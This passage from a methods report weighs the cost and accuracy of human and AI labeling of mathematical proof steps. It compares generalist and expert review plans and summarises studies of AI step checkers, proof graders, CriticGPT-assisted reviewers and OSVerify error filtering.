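In the mixed plan, two generalists label each school-level step, and an expert settles their disagreements and audits 300 of the steps that both accepted. One expert labels all the olympiad steps.

| Plan | Cost | True errors found (of 1,000) | Olympiad errors found (of 400) | False alarms | Cost per true error found |
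|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist per step | $26,000 | 700 | 160 | 450 | $37 |
| Majority of three generalists | $78,000 | 724 | 141 | 65 | $108 |
| One expert per step | $130,000 | 900 | 360 | 180 | $144 |
| Mixed | $116,600 | 944 | 360 | 102 | $124 |

The single-generalist plan has by far the lowest cost per true error, mostly because school-level errors are cheap to find, but it misses 240 of the 400 olympiad errors. The mixed plan finds more errors, at about $370 for each additional one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for.

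The mixed plan finds more errors than the all-expert plan because each school-level step gets at least two readings. It saves only about 10%, since the olympiad steps cost $100,000 under either plan. If 9,000 of the steps were school-level, it would save about 30%.

These figures may slightly understate the cost of the mixed plan, because an expert who settles a disagreement might also have to read the steps before it. Doubling the cost of the escalated and audited steps would add $4,600, but the mixed plan would still be cheaper than the all-expert one.

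The project could also have three generalists screen the olympiad steps and pay an expert to read only the steps that at least one of them flags. This would save about $19,000 but miss 78 of the 360 errors that the expert would find by reading every step. Screening this way is expensive because three generalists cost three fifths as much as the expert.

### How well AI checkers label steps

An AI checker could do this screening much more cheaply. On *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly labeled 94% of the correct steps and 79% of the incorrect ones. Other models were much weaker at finding errors:

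| AI checker | Correct steps it accepted | Incorrect steps it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 90% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better checkers. But stronger models now write the solutions too, and the errors in those solutions may be harder to find.

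The 79% figure also overstates how well GPT-5 finds new errors. *Hard2Verify* counts steps that inherit an earlier error as incorrect, so a checker that finds one error can often label several later steps correctly. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 only for the first error, it chose the right step in 63% of the faulty solutions.

GPT-5 was better at finding the first incorrect step when it labeled every step and the researchers took the first one marked incorrect. Its harmonic-mean score rose from 70 to 76. Pandit and colleagues suspect that this prompt makes a model inspect each step more closely, but the same prompt lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45 to 34, so a project should try both prompts in its pilot.

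On *Hard2Verify*, where 42% of the steps are incorrect, about 91% of GPT-5's flags are right. If only 10% of the steps were incorrect, about 61% of its flags would be right.

Asking the same model repeatedly may not help much. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and found no meaningful improvement, probably because the runs make many of the same mistakes. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71.

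### How well AI graders judge whole proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and grading guidelines to score solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On 840 solutions from 14 models, the correlation between its average scores and those of human experts was 0.96 for the basic problems and 0.93 for the advanced ones. Over 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

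These correlations use each model's average score over 30 problems, so many mistakes on individual proofs cancel out. A grader that took a point off every proof could also have a perfect correlation with human scores. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades have to be right.

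Models also sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four grade classes of roughly equal size, without a reference solution or guidelines. The most accurate model, o3, chose the same class as the human graders 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. This test and ProofAutoGrader's differ in both the aids provided and the scoring method, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results came from the reference solutions.

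Small models can grade proofs well when they have a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive open models grade the same 1,000 solutions as pass or fail. On a sample of 200, two of the three were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at matching human decisions. The cheapest model cost about a sixth of a cent per proof, compared with 16 cents for Claude Opus 4.7.

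Grayzel compared two ways to combine the verdicts of three models. Under majority voting, human graders had also passed 74% of the proofs the models passed. Requiring all three models to pass a proof raised this to 86%, but lowered the share of good proofs that passed from 91% to 78%. The stricter rule is better when accepting a bad proof is the greater danger, but it sends more good proofs to a person for rereading.

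The results also show that different models can make many of the same errors. The published rates imply that the three models wrongly passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the 659 proofs that humans had failed. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have wrongly passed about 3 of these proofs. All three actually passed about 45, a gap too large to ignore even though some of these may be borderline cases or human grading errors.

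*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) more recently tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded olympiad proofs with a reference solution. Medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad then graded 50 of the proofs without seeing the model's scores. They agreed with the model on whether the proof solved the problem in 48 cases. In the other two, the model failed a proof that the medalists passed. The exact scores matched in 30 cases, and the model's score was lower in the other 20.

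The medalists accepted all 36 proofs that the model had passed, which is a good result but from a small sample. Even if about 8% of the model's passes were wrong, it would have roughly a 5% chance of a perfect record on 36 proofs. Hasan and colleagues gave each medalist different proofs, so we can't tell how often two medalists would have agreed on the same proof.

### Whether AI help makes labelers better

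OpenAI ran an early test of people working with an AI checker, using code instead of mathematics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticize AI-written programs. It found more deliberately inserted bugs than paid contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

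McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' weaker results, ranked from most to least important. The contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some bugs were hard to spot. If the researchers are right, thoroughness mattered more than specialist knowledge, but they judged this from reading the reviews and didn't measure it.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. They found more of the serious problems than contractors working without CriticGPT. They reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than the unaided contractors.

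AI criticism can also help recheck accepted work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who reread the answer with the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

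This supports using AI to choose labels for an additional audit. It doesn't mean that the criticism made people four times better at finding problems, since CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers and may also have led some contractors to believe in problems that weren't real. The project still needs a random audit to catch errors the AI misses.

The study didn't compare assisted contractors with stronger programmers, so it can't show whether AI help would let generalists match experts. The answer isn't obvious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a generalist has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95% on olympiad steps, and gets help from a checker with GPT-5's rates on *Hard2Verify*. If the generalist accepts 90% of the checker's true flags and half of its false ones, and otherwise labels steps as before, the pair would have a sensitivity of about 79% and a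 specificity of about 92%.

This is much better than the generalist alone, but no better than the checker alone. The generalist would be worth paying for only if they rejected more of the checker's false flags or caught more of the errors it misses. The checker's help could even make those missed errors harder to catch, if people relax when it reports no problem.

A project can test whether an AI checker's comments mislead generalists by showing the comments to some generalists and not to others, and having graduate mathematicians label the same steps without them. The set should include errors that the checker missed and correct steps that it criticised, and the project should score these two kinds of step separately. If the generalists who see the comments accept many false criticisms, they are deferring to the checker. If they miss more of the errors that the checker missed than the other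 generalists do, they are treating the lack of a comment as a sign that a step is correct.

### Where AI checkers fit in the procedure

In one promising arrangement, AI proposes specific errors and someone else decides whether they are real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated version called OSVerify. It breaks a solution into smaller and smaller parts, asks a model to propose errors in each, and has a model check each proposal against the full solution. It rejects the solution if the check confirms a serious error.

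gpt-oss-120B was much better at checking a named error than at judging a whole solution. On a set of research-level proofs, it ranked a randomly chosen real error above a false one about 90% of the time. It ranked a faulty whole solution as more suspicious than a valid one 68% of the time. People may also find named errors easier to check. A generalist who would not have questioned step 9 of the circle proof might confirm the gap after reading that a stationary curve need not be a minimum.

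Nie and colleagues also give a formula for how much expert time such a filter saves. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of solutions that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

If one solution in ten is valid, experts working without a filter read ten solutions for each valid one. On the research-level set, 16 votes by gpt-oss-120B rejected about 36% of the invalid solutions and at most 5% of the valid ones, which would reduce the reading to about seven solutions per valid one. OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions at the same limit, which would reduce it to about five. Both rejection rates are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure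 performance.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after revision. AI checkers can therefore find errors in mathematics that most labelers would struggle to check. But a list of confirmed errors doesn't show how many errors the checker missed or how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

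Suppose that, in the invented budget, a checker with GPT-5's *Hard2Verify* rates screened the 4,000 olympiad steps and an expert read only those it flagged. The expert would read about 520 steps for $13,000 and confirm about 283 errors. Screening with three generalists would find almost the same number but cost about $81,000 in total. The real saving would be smaller because the expert would also have to read some of the surrounding proof. A checker that finds only 63% of first errors would also probably miss more errors than this example assumes.

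This trade-off can make sense for training data. The project can run the checker on every solution, escalate whatever it flags, and keep the random audit for steps that both the checker and the labelers accepted.

Experts should label every step of a test set for AI checkers before they see any AI output. If a checker decides which steps the experts read, the errors it misses will be marked as correct steps in the answer key, and other checkers that miss the same errors will be scored as right. After labeling, the experts can use a checker to look for mistakes in their own labels.
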